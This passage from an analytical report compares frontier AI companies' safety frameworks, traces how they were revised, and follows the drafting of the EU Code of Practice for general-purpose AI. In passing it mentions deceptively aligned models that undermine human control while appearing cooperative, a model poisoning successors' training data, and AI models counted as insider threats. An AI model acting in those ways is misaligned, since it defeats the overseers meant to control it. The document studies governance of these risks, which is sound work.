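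Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. If a competitor had already released a model that coached the volunteers just as well, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new and so had not reached the threshold. Each company could then release a dangerous model because another had done so first. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR quoted in March 2025, avoided this problem by comparing its models with the online resources available in 2023, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models.

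Meta's promise depends on what is already on the market, unlike the Seoul stop clause. Meta has a case for this condition, because withholding one more copy of a freely available weapon recipe protects nobody and hurts the company. Its security promise is also conditional, since at the critical level Meta will protect a model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

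Cohere starts from its customers, which are businesses, and concentrates on the risks most relevant to them. Its framework contains a chart of four possible harms with a rating for likelihood and another for severity:

- A model that summarises job applications produces a discriminatory result. Cohere rates both likelihood and severity high.
- A model writes insecure code for a company's developers. Both ratings are medium to high.
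- Someone uses a writing assistant to produce stories involving child sexual abuse. The severity is very high, but the likelihood in a business is low.
- Someone has a model write malware. The severity is high to very high, and the likelihood again low.

Cohere rates the likelihood as low in the last two cases because businesses typically control how employees use their tools. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. Its ratings therefore depend on the setting, whereas Meta's depend mainly on the model. Cohere also lets customers run its models on their own computers, where it has no access to their data or systems, and relies on those customers to monitor for misuse. In these deployments, the low rating depends on controls that Cohere cannot observe.

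Cohere's focus on ordinary harms is defensible. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that companies that attend only to advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities neglect harms that models already cause. They include large-scale discrimination among the risks that can become intolerable. But they also want companies to set limits in advance, which Cohere does not do. Its chart shows malware as very harmful and unlikely, but not how likely it would have to become before Cohere withheld a model.

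### What governments did in Paris

The summit gave no government the job of checking the frameworks. Its closing declaration only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The United States, home to more than half the Seoul signatories, and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration. Britain's AI Safety Institute studied what the frameworks had in common, but Stelling and colleagues list its analysis among those that gave no scores. The public grades came from the Midas Project, which could embarrass companies but had no power to make them produce missing documents.

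Governments also missed the target they had set in Seoul, which was to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk in time for Paris. Raman and colleagues recount that in January 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners called on those attending to supplement the companies' promises with concrete thresholds, and on the network of national AI safety institutes to help produce a roadmap.

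Setting thresholds was technically hard as well as politically awkward. A risk threshold would combine a disaster's probability with its severity, but Raman and colleagues expect estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A capability threshold is easier to test but is an imperfect proxy for risk. Raman and colleagues recommended "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, so that governments would not have to wait for the measurements to improve.

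The Paris summit produced no shared international risk threshold, so each company kept the one it had set for itself. A month later, METR observed that there was still no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. The EU's drafters were already trying another approach. In the second draft of the Code, dated 19 December 2024, they asked companies to set out the conditions under which they would not proceed with a model because its safeguards were insufficient.

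## How the early frameworks changed before the Code, 2024 to July 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and all three had rewritten them by the time the EU published its Code. The Seoul commitments allowed this if companies published their reasons, which they mostly did. The new versions describe dangerous capabilities in more detail and explain more clearly who makes which decisions. They also drop or weaken several specific promises, and each lets the company do less if a competitor does less.

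### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic replaced its policy five months after signing the pledge, and listed the pledge among the commitments the new version helps to satisfy. The table compares Anthropic's original policy (2023) with version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). "Effective compute" measures the computation used in training, counting better algorithms as extra computation. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's safety levels, and the lowest that none of its models had yet required.

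| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Passing half of a set of tasks triggers ASL-3 | Comparable skill is a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing | Looser |
| Automated AI research | Only a guess about what the fourth level might cover | A threshold of its own | Tighter |
| Cyberattacks | Among the misuse risks that could trigger ASL-3 | Under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold | Looser |
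| Test interval | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold increase, or every six months | Looser |
| Test design | Tests set in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer | A reasoned case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Less precise |
| Theft by states | States cannot steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense" | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | Looser |
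| Outside scrutiny | Audits suggested for the fourth level only | Outside review of procedures about once a year, and notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Tighter |

A model reaches the new research threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. The second condition applies when two years of growth at that rate happen in one year, which is an increase of roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

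Anthropic published reasons for most of the looser terms. It no longer believed the self-replication skills it had first chosen were dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards. It moved away from fixed tests because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It gave up the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet predict how large a buffer a model needed.

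In a review of its framework's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The review also found that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. That supports Anthropic's argument, since frequent tests offer little protection if they are weak. But critics of self-regulation expect companies to extend deadlines they have missed, and Anthropic needed no outside approval for the change.

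The new security terms reduce protection against hostile states, although Anthropic's changelog describes them as a clarification. The first version promised to make theft expensive for these states, while the second excludes the states most determined to try from its protections. The policy's stated reason is that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to what such states can already do.

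The changelog omits the change on cyberattacks and the removal of a 2023 commitment. Anthropic had promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training. Version 2.0 has no equivalent, so the company is no longer committed to budgeting for a pause, and without that budgeting a promise to pause will be harder to keep.

The promise itself remained in the policy. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) may approve interim measures that give the same assurance. If no such measures exist, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights. It will not train an equally or more capable model until the ASL-3 security measures are in place. This is more explicit than the first version and close to paragraph IV of the pledge,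 although Anthropic adds that the stronger steps "should rarely be necessary".

### Two smaller revisions in spring 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, mostly tightened the policy. It added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the research threshold in two and made security against theft by states the minimum for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Anthropic had previously only expected to need that level of security for such a model.

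The same revision dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic had called this its iterative commitment and used it to answer the objection that its higher levels were undefined. It now promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The reason is plausible, but the new promise is weaker because Anthropic could reconsider its thresholds and leave them unchanged.

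Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May and changed one footnote on theft by employees. Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, state-compromised or not. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so the ASL-3 standard no longer covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

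Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threshold concerns help for large numbers of unskilled people, who are more likely to get that help by bypassing a public model's safeguards than from a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal a copy anyway. Anthropic may be right about the most likely route, but one stolen copy can reach many people if the thief publishes it. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it, with the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

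### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the beta version of December 2023 and its four categories. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three categories that meet these criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

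**Persuasion** was the most disputed removal. OpenAI argued that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to voluntary. Fortune also noted that persuasiveness is not always harmful, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

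Dropping persuasion loosened OpenAI's framework but did not breach the Seoul pledge, which lets each company choose which severe risks to cover. Anthropic had never included persuasion either, because it considered the capability too poorly understood. OpenAI's criteria exclude slow damage by design. A model that shifted a few votes in every election would not meet them, because it would cause no immediate disaster.

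OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it promises to study further but sets no thresholds for. It explained that nobody can properly study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The list also includes self-replication and the ability to act alone for long periods, both formerly part of the "model autonomy" category. The rest of that category, AI self-improvement, got its own thresholds. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024. This part of the revision is tighter because OpenAI can test for these levels more directly than for autonomy in general.

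OpenAI's rule on release changed more in form than in substance. OpenAI previously scored a model after applying safeguards. It now rates the model's capability first, and can release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A dangerous model with good safeguards could be released under either rule, but the new one assesses capability and safeguards separately and requires a Safeguards Report on whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and its leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group.

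OpenAI wrote that, for Critical models, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. This commitment goes further than those in most frameworks because it covers development and requires no decision by a manager. But the halt may never take effect, because OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Once OpenAI had written a standard for Critical models, a judgment about whether the safeguards met that standard would replace the automatic halt.

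OpenAI's testing became less regular. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework tied tests to every doubling of effective compute. The second version ties them mainly to releases, with tests during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify them. OpenAI said it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

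### Google DeepMind's second version

Google DeepMind revised its framework once in this period, in February 2025. The first version described several levels of security without matching them to particular dangers. The second recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. It also adds an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. Both changes made the framework stricter, and Google DeepMind explained them when it announced the new version.

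Google DeepMind's promises on testing and stopping became vaguer. In May 2024, it aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. In the 2025 version, it said only that it would test its most powerful models regularly. In 2024, it also said that if a model set off an early warning before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. Under the 2025 version, its response plan may include such a hold.

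### Clauses about careless competitors

In 2023 Anthropic said that, to prevent a "race to the bottom", it would ignore rival language models when judging how much danger its own model added. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

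A footnote in version 2.0 contains a much wider exception. If another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic promises in the same document to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but the changelog omits this exception, and the company's reason for it appears only in the footnote.

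OpenAI added its own clause six months later, and announced it openly.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Limit on added risk | None stated, though Anthropic expects its own share to be small | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm |
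| Lowest level allowed | None | More protective than the rival's safeguards |
| Duties | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information to support it |

Google DeepMind's version is broader and has fewer conditions. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry and says they are of little use to society unless everyone adopts them. It also says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do.

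These clauses may conflict with paragraph IV of the pledge, which has no exception for competitors. Suppose a rival releases a model that can coach a novice through making a known biological weapon, and doesn't block such requests. Anthropic has a model with the same ability and a strict block, which annoys legitimate biologists. Could Anthropic relax the block without breaking the pledge?

The rival's release does not bring the model back below the threshold, because Anthropic measures against a fixed 2023 baseline and OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Whether the company keeps its pledge then depends on what counts as adequate mitigation. Relaxing the block breaks paragraph IV if adequate mitigation means keeping the danger from this one model below a fixed level, but the company may comply if it means adding little to the danger that the world already faces. The Seoul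 text is loose enough to allow the second meaning.

OpenAI's clause fits that meaning fairly well, because it forbids any meaningful increase in overall risk. Anthropic's doesn't, because the company describes its Required Safeguards as those intended to reduce risk "to acceptable levels". Lowering them without another change would therefore mean accepting a risk that is unacceptable by Anthropic's own definition. To do so, Anthropic would have to rely on the preamble's permission to change its approach in public. The clause is therefore advance notice of a revision, and is hard to defend as a standing exception to the stop clause.

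The companies' argument has merit. OpenAI points out that another developer's reckless release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the risk. If OpenAI stayed strict, it would then lose customers for little gain in safety. A company without such a clause could still loosen its safeguards by rewriting its framework, and OpenAI's clause at least sets conditions for loosening them.

According to Fortune, the clause was one of the main things critics objected to in OpenAI's update. The objection is that each company can truthfully call its own contribution to risk small while the contributions add up. Anthropic itself had made this objection in 2023, and Stelling and colleagues made it about measuring risk against competitors. A second unguarded model also adds risk, particularly if it has far more users or is harder to trick into giving wrong answers. And a promise to stop matters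 most when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, as it would once a rival has gone ahead.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses this, because two companies with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other. But OpenAI only has to be more protective than the least careful developer, and if that developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet the requirement. OpenAI can also reach the same result less visibly, without meeting the four conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments".

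Despite the objection, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still addresses commitments related to competitors, in a separate appendix.

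## Writing the EU Code, 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act's duties for powerful models, set out in Article 55, were agreed before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge can't have caused them. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Council, in which the member states' governments sit, gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their pledge.

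The Seoul pledge could still have shaped the Code, which independent experts wrote between October 2024 and July 2025. The drafts repeat some of the pledge's wording and refer to it once by name. Much else in them came from other sources, and the experts weakened several provisions during drafting, including the duty to publish a framework.

### How the experts worked

The AI Act is product-safety legislation, as the American think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and such laws rely on European standards bodies for technical detail. Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance* that standards can take years to write, while the duties for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025. The Code was meant to fill the gap until standards were ready.

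The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, in four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part.

The chairs released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, on 14 November. They gave participants two weeks to comment and received 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the same experts, followed on 19 December and received 336 responses. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025. The Act required the final text by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

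### Traces of the pledge

Article 56(1) of the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up a code. The chairs repeated this requirement in all three drafts, but their examples were the work of AI safety institutes and standards organisations, not company pledges. Recital 110 also mentions international approaches, in a list of dangers that includes chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Negotiators settled that list before the Seoul summit, so it can't refer to the Seoul commitments.

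The clearest link is in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), also by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues. Under one measure, a company would state in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model. The chairs explained that a company need not seek such input, but must be open about "its presence (and by default its absence)". As the precedent, they cited paragraph VIII of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("Outcome 3.VIII"), under which companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. The citation appears in a note for a possible recital and would not have bound anyone, but it shows that the drafters had read the Commitments closely.

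The Code's third draft also copies from the Seoul commitments without attribution. Paragraph VII of the commitments lets companies withhold details that would divulge "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The same eleven words appear in the draft's rule on what a company may redact from a published framework, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

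The framework is the most important thing the two texts have in common, but it is weaker evidence that the Code descends from the pledge. A "Safety and Security Framework" was already Measure 7 of the Code's first draft in November 2024, when only five of the eventual twenty Seoul signatories had published one, so the drafters were not simply writing down what the pledge had already achieved. They may have taken the idea from the pledge, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and the British government had described the practice before the Bletchley summit. Soder and Prović see the Code as building on a consensus that also includes the G7's Hiroshima Process principles for advanced AI and American guidance on risk management. On this account, the pledge and the Code are alike partly because they draw on the same earlier work.

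Several drafters had worked on the summits or for the institutes that grew out of them. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul pledge's promise to halt, chaired the working group on technical mitigation. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the international scientific report that Bengio led. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute. Their part of the second draft included the commitment on when to go ahead with a model, the closest equivalent to the Seoul stop clause. Their careers make it likely that the Seoul commitments influenced the Code, but do not prove it, since the same people would also have known the older company frameworks.

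The third draft gives other sources for much of its detail:

| Part of the third draft | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Openness about outside input | Paragraph VIII of the Seoul pledge |
| What a company may redact | Wording of paragraph VII of the pledge, without a citation |
| Meaning of "systemic risk" | Article 3(65) of the AI Act |
| Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Article 73 of the Act, on high-risk AI systems |
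| Allocation of responsibility inside a company | International risk-management standards and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework |
| Protection of model weights | Security levels defined by the research organisation RAND |
| Definition of a fully open model | The 2025 International AI Safety Report |

The pledge, then, was one source among several. It contributed most to the rules on what companies disclose, which the chairs later loosened.

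### Which risks companies must assess

The pledge lets each company choose which severe risks to list. The Code's drafters wanted a common list and argued for months over what to include.

In the first draft, companies promised to "draw from the elements of this taxonomy of systemic risks" when they assessed a model. Large-scale discrimination was among the main types, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft made only four types compulsory:

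- cyber offence, meaning abilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's decisions and causes significant harm on a large scale;
- loss of control over autonomous models.

Discrimination moved to a second list "for potential consideration", which also included privacy, democratic processes, the environment and financial stability. A company would assess a risk on that list only if it could reasonably foresee that its model posed the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models.

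The chairs called the excluded risks serious but thought that other rules dealt with them better, including data-protection law and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. Their reading was reasonable, because a recruitment tool can discriminate without a frontier model and the legal definition of systemic risk covers only dangers specific to the most capable models. But the definition also names fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions discrimination and disinformation, so the law supports a broader reading too. The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks and adds a process in which companies consider the wider types of risk before deciding what else to assess.

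Even the shorter list went beyond what some companies were doing. It still included harmful manipulation in March 2025, a month before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

The chairs made a less conspicuous change to the tiers, the levels of danger that companies define for each risk. The December draft would have placed them on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". In March the chairs removed this because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. One company could define its highest cyber tier as breaking into a simulated network in one attempt out of ten, while a rival could define its own as doing work that would take a skilled hacker a week. Both could comply with the March text, and nobody could easily tell which company was stricter. A comparable scale would have shown how far apart their limits were,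 though it would not have made them the same. It would have been a modest step towards the common thresholds that governments had just failed to produce in Paris.

### Evaluation by outsiders

Under the pledge, companies consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The Code's drafters sought stricter terms from the start. The first draft included a measure on "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments", which became a commitment on "External risk assessment" in the second draft.

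The third draft contains the most detailed version of the requirement for independent assessment. From 2 November 2025, companies would need independent assessors to examine each new model before release, "for all systemic risks identified". The chairs also specified that assessors need enough computing power, enough time and, where necessary, access to versions of the model without safeguards. They gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

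Two main kinds of model were exempt from outside assessment. The first was a model derived from one that had already passed, such as a compressed copy with no new abilities. The second was a model "similarly safe as or safer than" another on the market. To qualify, the new model could not have additional capabilities or score higher than the existing one on any relevant test.

The comparison resembles the competitor clauses in company frameworks, but the chairs set stricter limits on it. The older model must have met its developer's criteria for acceptable risk or have been on the market before 2 May 2025. It must also be transparent enough for the company to judge its safety, which the draft assumes only for fully open-source models and the company's own. A company would therefore find it hard to use a rival's careless release of a closed model as an excuse. The cut-off date is more questionable,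 because a model released before it could serve as the benchmark without having gone through the Code's process.

The chairs made several concessions to critics:

- They delayed the requirement until November because stakeholders doubted that there were enough qualified assessors.
- Companies could refuse an assessor who would not protect trade secrets, even if they then found nobody.
- A company that searched properly and found no assessor could still release its model, but had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when it judged the risk.
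- The AI Office no longer appeared as a possible assessor. The chairs said they had never meant that it must play this role before release.

In return, the third draft gave outside researchers free access for approved research and a promise not to retaliate against those who followed the rules, even if they published embarrassing results. This replaced the second draft's "non-restrictive access to deployed models", which had worried some stakeholders.

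The final Code keeps outside evaluation, but only "under specific circumstances", as Soder and Prović put it. This is still much firmer than the pledge, which let a company decide that no outside evaluation was appropriate.

### The decision to go ahead

The first two drafts had a separate provision on "Development and deployment decisions". In the third draft, the chairs merged it with the step in which a company compares a model's measured risk with the limits the company has set. Companies would use the comparison "to inform the decision of whether or not to proceed" with development, release or use.

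Read alone, "inform" is weaker than the pledge, because a company could know that a model is too dangerous and still release it. The more detailed measures narrowed this gap. A company that judged a risk unacceptable had to take "appropriate steps" to make it acceptable, then repeat the analysis before proceeding. For an unreleased model, the examples of such steps were adding safeguards and not releasing it. If the model was already on the market, the company would restrict, withdraw or recall it, or "otherwise address" the risk, which could cover almost any response.

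The firmer rule was in the company's own framework, which had to describe the conditions under which development, release or use "will not proceed due to insufficient mitigations". This is close to paragraph IV of the pledge, but the company also had to explain how it would stop, including how it would fall back on another model. A company can withdraw a model its customers depend on much more easily if it has a replacement ready.

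The chairs illustrated the limits with two invented tiers, which they said showed only the structure. In the first, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. A company must not let a model reach this tier without very strong security, which the chairs noted does not yet exist. In the second, a model sabotages later models by poisoning their training data. The chairs listed measures to keep a model from reaching this tier, but named no safeguards that would make it tolerable. The Seoul definition, by contrast, treats every threshold as tolerable if the company mitigates the risk well enough.

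The third draft made companies' decisions to release models harder to scrutinise. Under the second draft, a company would have given a broader account of why it released a model. The third limited this to why the remaining risk was acceptable, after stakeholders objected that many factors go into a release. The AI Office would therefore learn how a company assessed the risk, but not necessarily how commercial pressure affected its judgment.

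The final Code is stricter than the third draft on the central point. A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, whereas in the third draft this assessment only informed the decision. Each signatory still writes its own definition of "acceptable".

### From publication to confidential reports

The Seoul companies promised only one thing by a fixed date, which was to publish a framework. The second draft of the Code went further and required companies to publish both their frameworks and their Model Reports, or equivalent documents, with redactions where necessary.

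In the third draft, the chairs required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". They acknowledged that publishing was already common in the industry but said the narrower duty would "better align with the AI Act". Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks and to report incidents to the authorities, but it does not require them to publish anything, so a duty to publish had to be justified on safety grounds.

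Publication isn't hard to justify, since hospitals, power companies and rival developers can prepare better for a danger they know about, and the draft lists society's resilience among the benefits. But the company first judges whether publication is necessary, and it has commercial reasons to decide that it isn't. The final Code keeps the necessity condition and requires only summaries.

The third draft gave the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of any update, and the unredacted Model Report by the time of release. Under the Seoul pledge, no authority had a right to either document. This is hardening on Abbott and Snidal's scale, because a third party can now check what a company wrote. But the public lost access. Groups such as METR and the Midas Project could compare the Seoul companies only because the companies had promised to publish.

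### What else the chairs traded away

The second draft included sample "key performance indicators", measurable signs that a company was keeping a commitment. The chairs suggested that if a model had capability X, the company would apply safeguards Y, tracked by indicators Z. By March they had removed all the indicators. They considered many of them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without achieving its purpose. One indicator counted the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's full abilities. A company could log the hours and still do the work badly, while a small, skilled team might need fewer.

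This is a fair criticism of bad indicators, but without indicators the AI Office has fewer facts that can settle a dispute. It has to judge whether an evaluation was "rigorous" or "state-of-the-art", which takes expertise and is easier to dispute. The table shows other changes the chairs recorded in March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | The chairs' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat evaluations | Every six months | When circumstances change | Avoid unnecessary work |
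| Whether a company follows its framework | A separate assessment | No separate assessment, but updated Model Reports cover the question | Too much paperwork for the gain in safety |
| Security | Specific measures | A required level of protection, with examples of how to reach it | Earlier text too prescriptive |
| Models after retirement | Continued monitoring | No monitoring | Hard to do, especially once the weights are public |
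| Workers who report risks | A restatement of EU whistleblower law | A promise not to retaliate | Restating the law could create ambiguity |
| Records of serious incidents | Kept for 12 months | Kept for 36 months | 12 months too short |
| First report of a serious incident | Timing unclear to stakeholders | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Demand for clear, graduated deadlines |

The last two changes made the Code stricter, and so did part of the change on security. Companies had to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, and the chairs expanded the definition of insiders to include the company's own AI models. Two months later, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. The promise not to retaliate was weakened. The final Code has no separate commitment on it, but lists not retaliating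 against workers who report systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The final text also refers to the EU's whistleblower directive, but Soder and Prović think this probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where most of these companies have their staff.

The chairs wanted to spare companies from repeating the same analysis for near-identical models, but warned that too broad a definition of similarity could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for criticism. Soder and Prović report that the chairs expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at any time, while about 33 models had already passed the Act's compute threshold by July 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider can have several models, but Soder and Prović still see a gap between the chapter's intended and actual scope.

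### Who wanted the changes

The chairs' notes explain nearly every change but seldom identify who wanted it, and most refer only to "stakeholders". Some do identify the groups: providers in particular objected to paperwork, and small companies and civil-society groups wanted the Code to mention the whistleblower directive.

The chairs held separate workshops for model providers, in addition to the working groups that were open to everyone. The European Commission also lists a briefing for the AI Board, where member states sit, on 10 December 2024 and a meeting at the European Parliament the next day, shortly before the second draft appeared.

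Outside these meetings, Meta said publicly in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code as it then stood, and Google criticised the rules on copyright and outside testing. The next month, members of Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to protest that the third draft made it optional to address risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In April the US government also pressed the Commission over the Code.

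The outcome partly matches these demands. Companies got exemptions from outside testing, and the final Code gives fundamental rights a larger place than the third draft did. This doesn't show who persuaded whom, because the chairs had independent reasons for both changes and the shortage of qualified assessors was real. Companies also failed to get outside testing, the risk of manipulation or the duty to stop removed from the Code.

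### How far companies already complied on paper

If companies had already promised most of what the Code required, the Code would mainly turn those promises into duties, and objections that the drafters were inventing new burdens would be weaker.

Stelling and colleagues tested this in a separate study in spring 2025. For each measure in the third draft's sixteen safety and security commitments, they looked for matching passages in public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The documents included safety frameworks and model cards, the reports companies publish with new models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

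So the drafters had precedents for most of what they proposed, and a company that called the whole chapter unworkable would have had to explain why its competitors had promised similar things. But a relevant passage may promise much less than the matching measure requires. For example, a company that writes that it "may consider" outside testing has not committed to any. The researchers did not claim to measure legal compliance, and public documents can't show whether a company keeps its promises or has good practices it doesn't describe.

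Five companies are also a minority of the Seoul signatories. The Code would require a lot of new work from a developer such as Mistral AI, which had published no framework.

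## How the safety and security chapter works

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments that form a procedure for managing risk. A company writes one framework covering all its models. Before it releases a model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It sends the AI Office a Model Report on the results, and after release it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

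Between these full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving more users access to the model. If a result is worrying, the company tests the model more closely or runs a new full assessment. The procedure therefore starts during development, well before the company decides on a release.

Suppose the hypothetical company from the earlier example has signed the Code and wants to release Heron, its first model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The company set its cyber threshold at a model taking over a simulated corporate network in more than one in ten attempts.

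### The framework

In its framework, the company describes and justifies its tiers, outlines the safeguards each one requires, and explains when it will run the lighter tests. It also describes who is responsible for what, how it will revise the framework, and whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions to go ahead.

In the framework, the company must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. If the company expects Heron's successor to reach the next cyber tier within a year, it knows how long it has to build stronger security.

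METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a tier might look like. A model reaches METR's cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would secure the weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, watch for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may be insufficient.

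Companies can organise responsibility for risk in several ways, but the following arrangement normally counts as sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management. The heads of research and product manage the risks their work creates, and another executive, who runs neither department, monitors them. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role advises the board on whether the system works. This would be a change for the many developers whose earlier frameworks gave internal auditors no role.

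### Four compulsory risks and a search for others

Every signatory must assess the four risks carried over from the third draft:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to obtain a weapon or by making the weapon more destructive.
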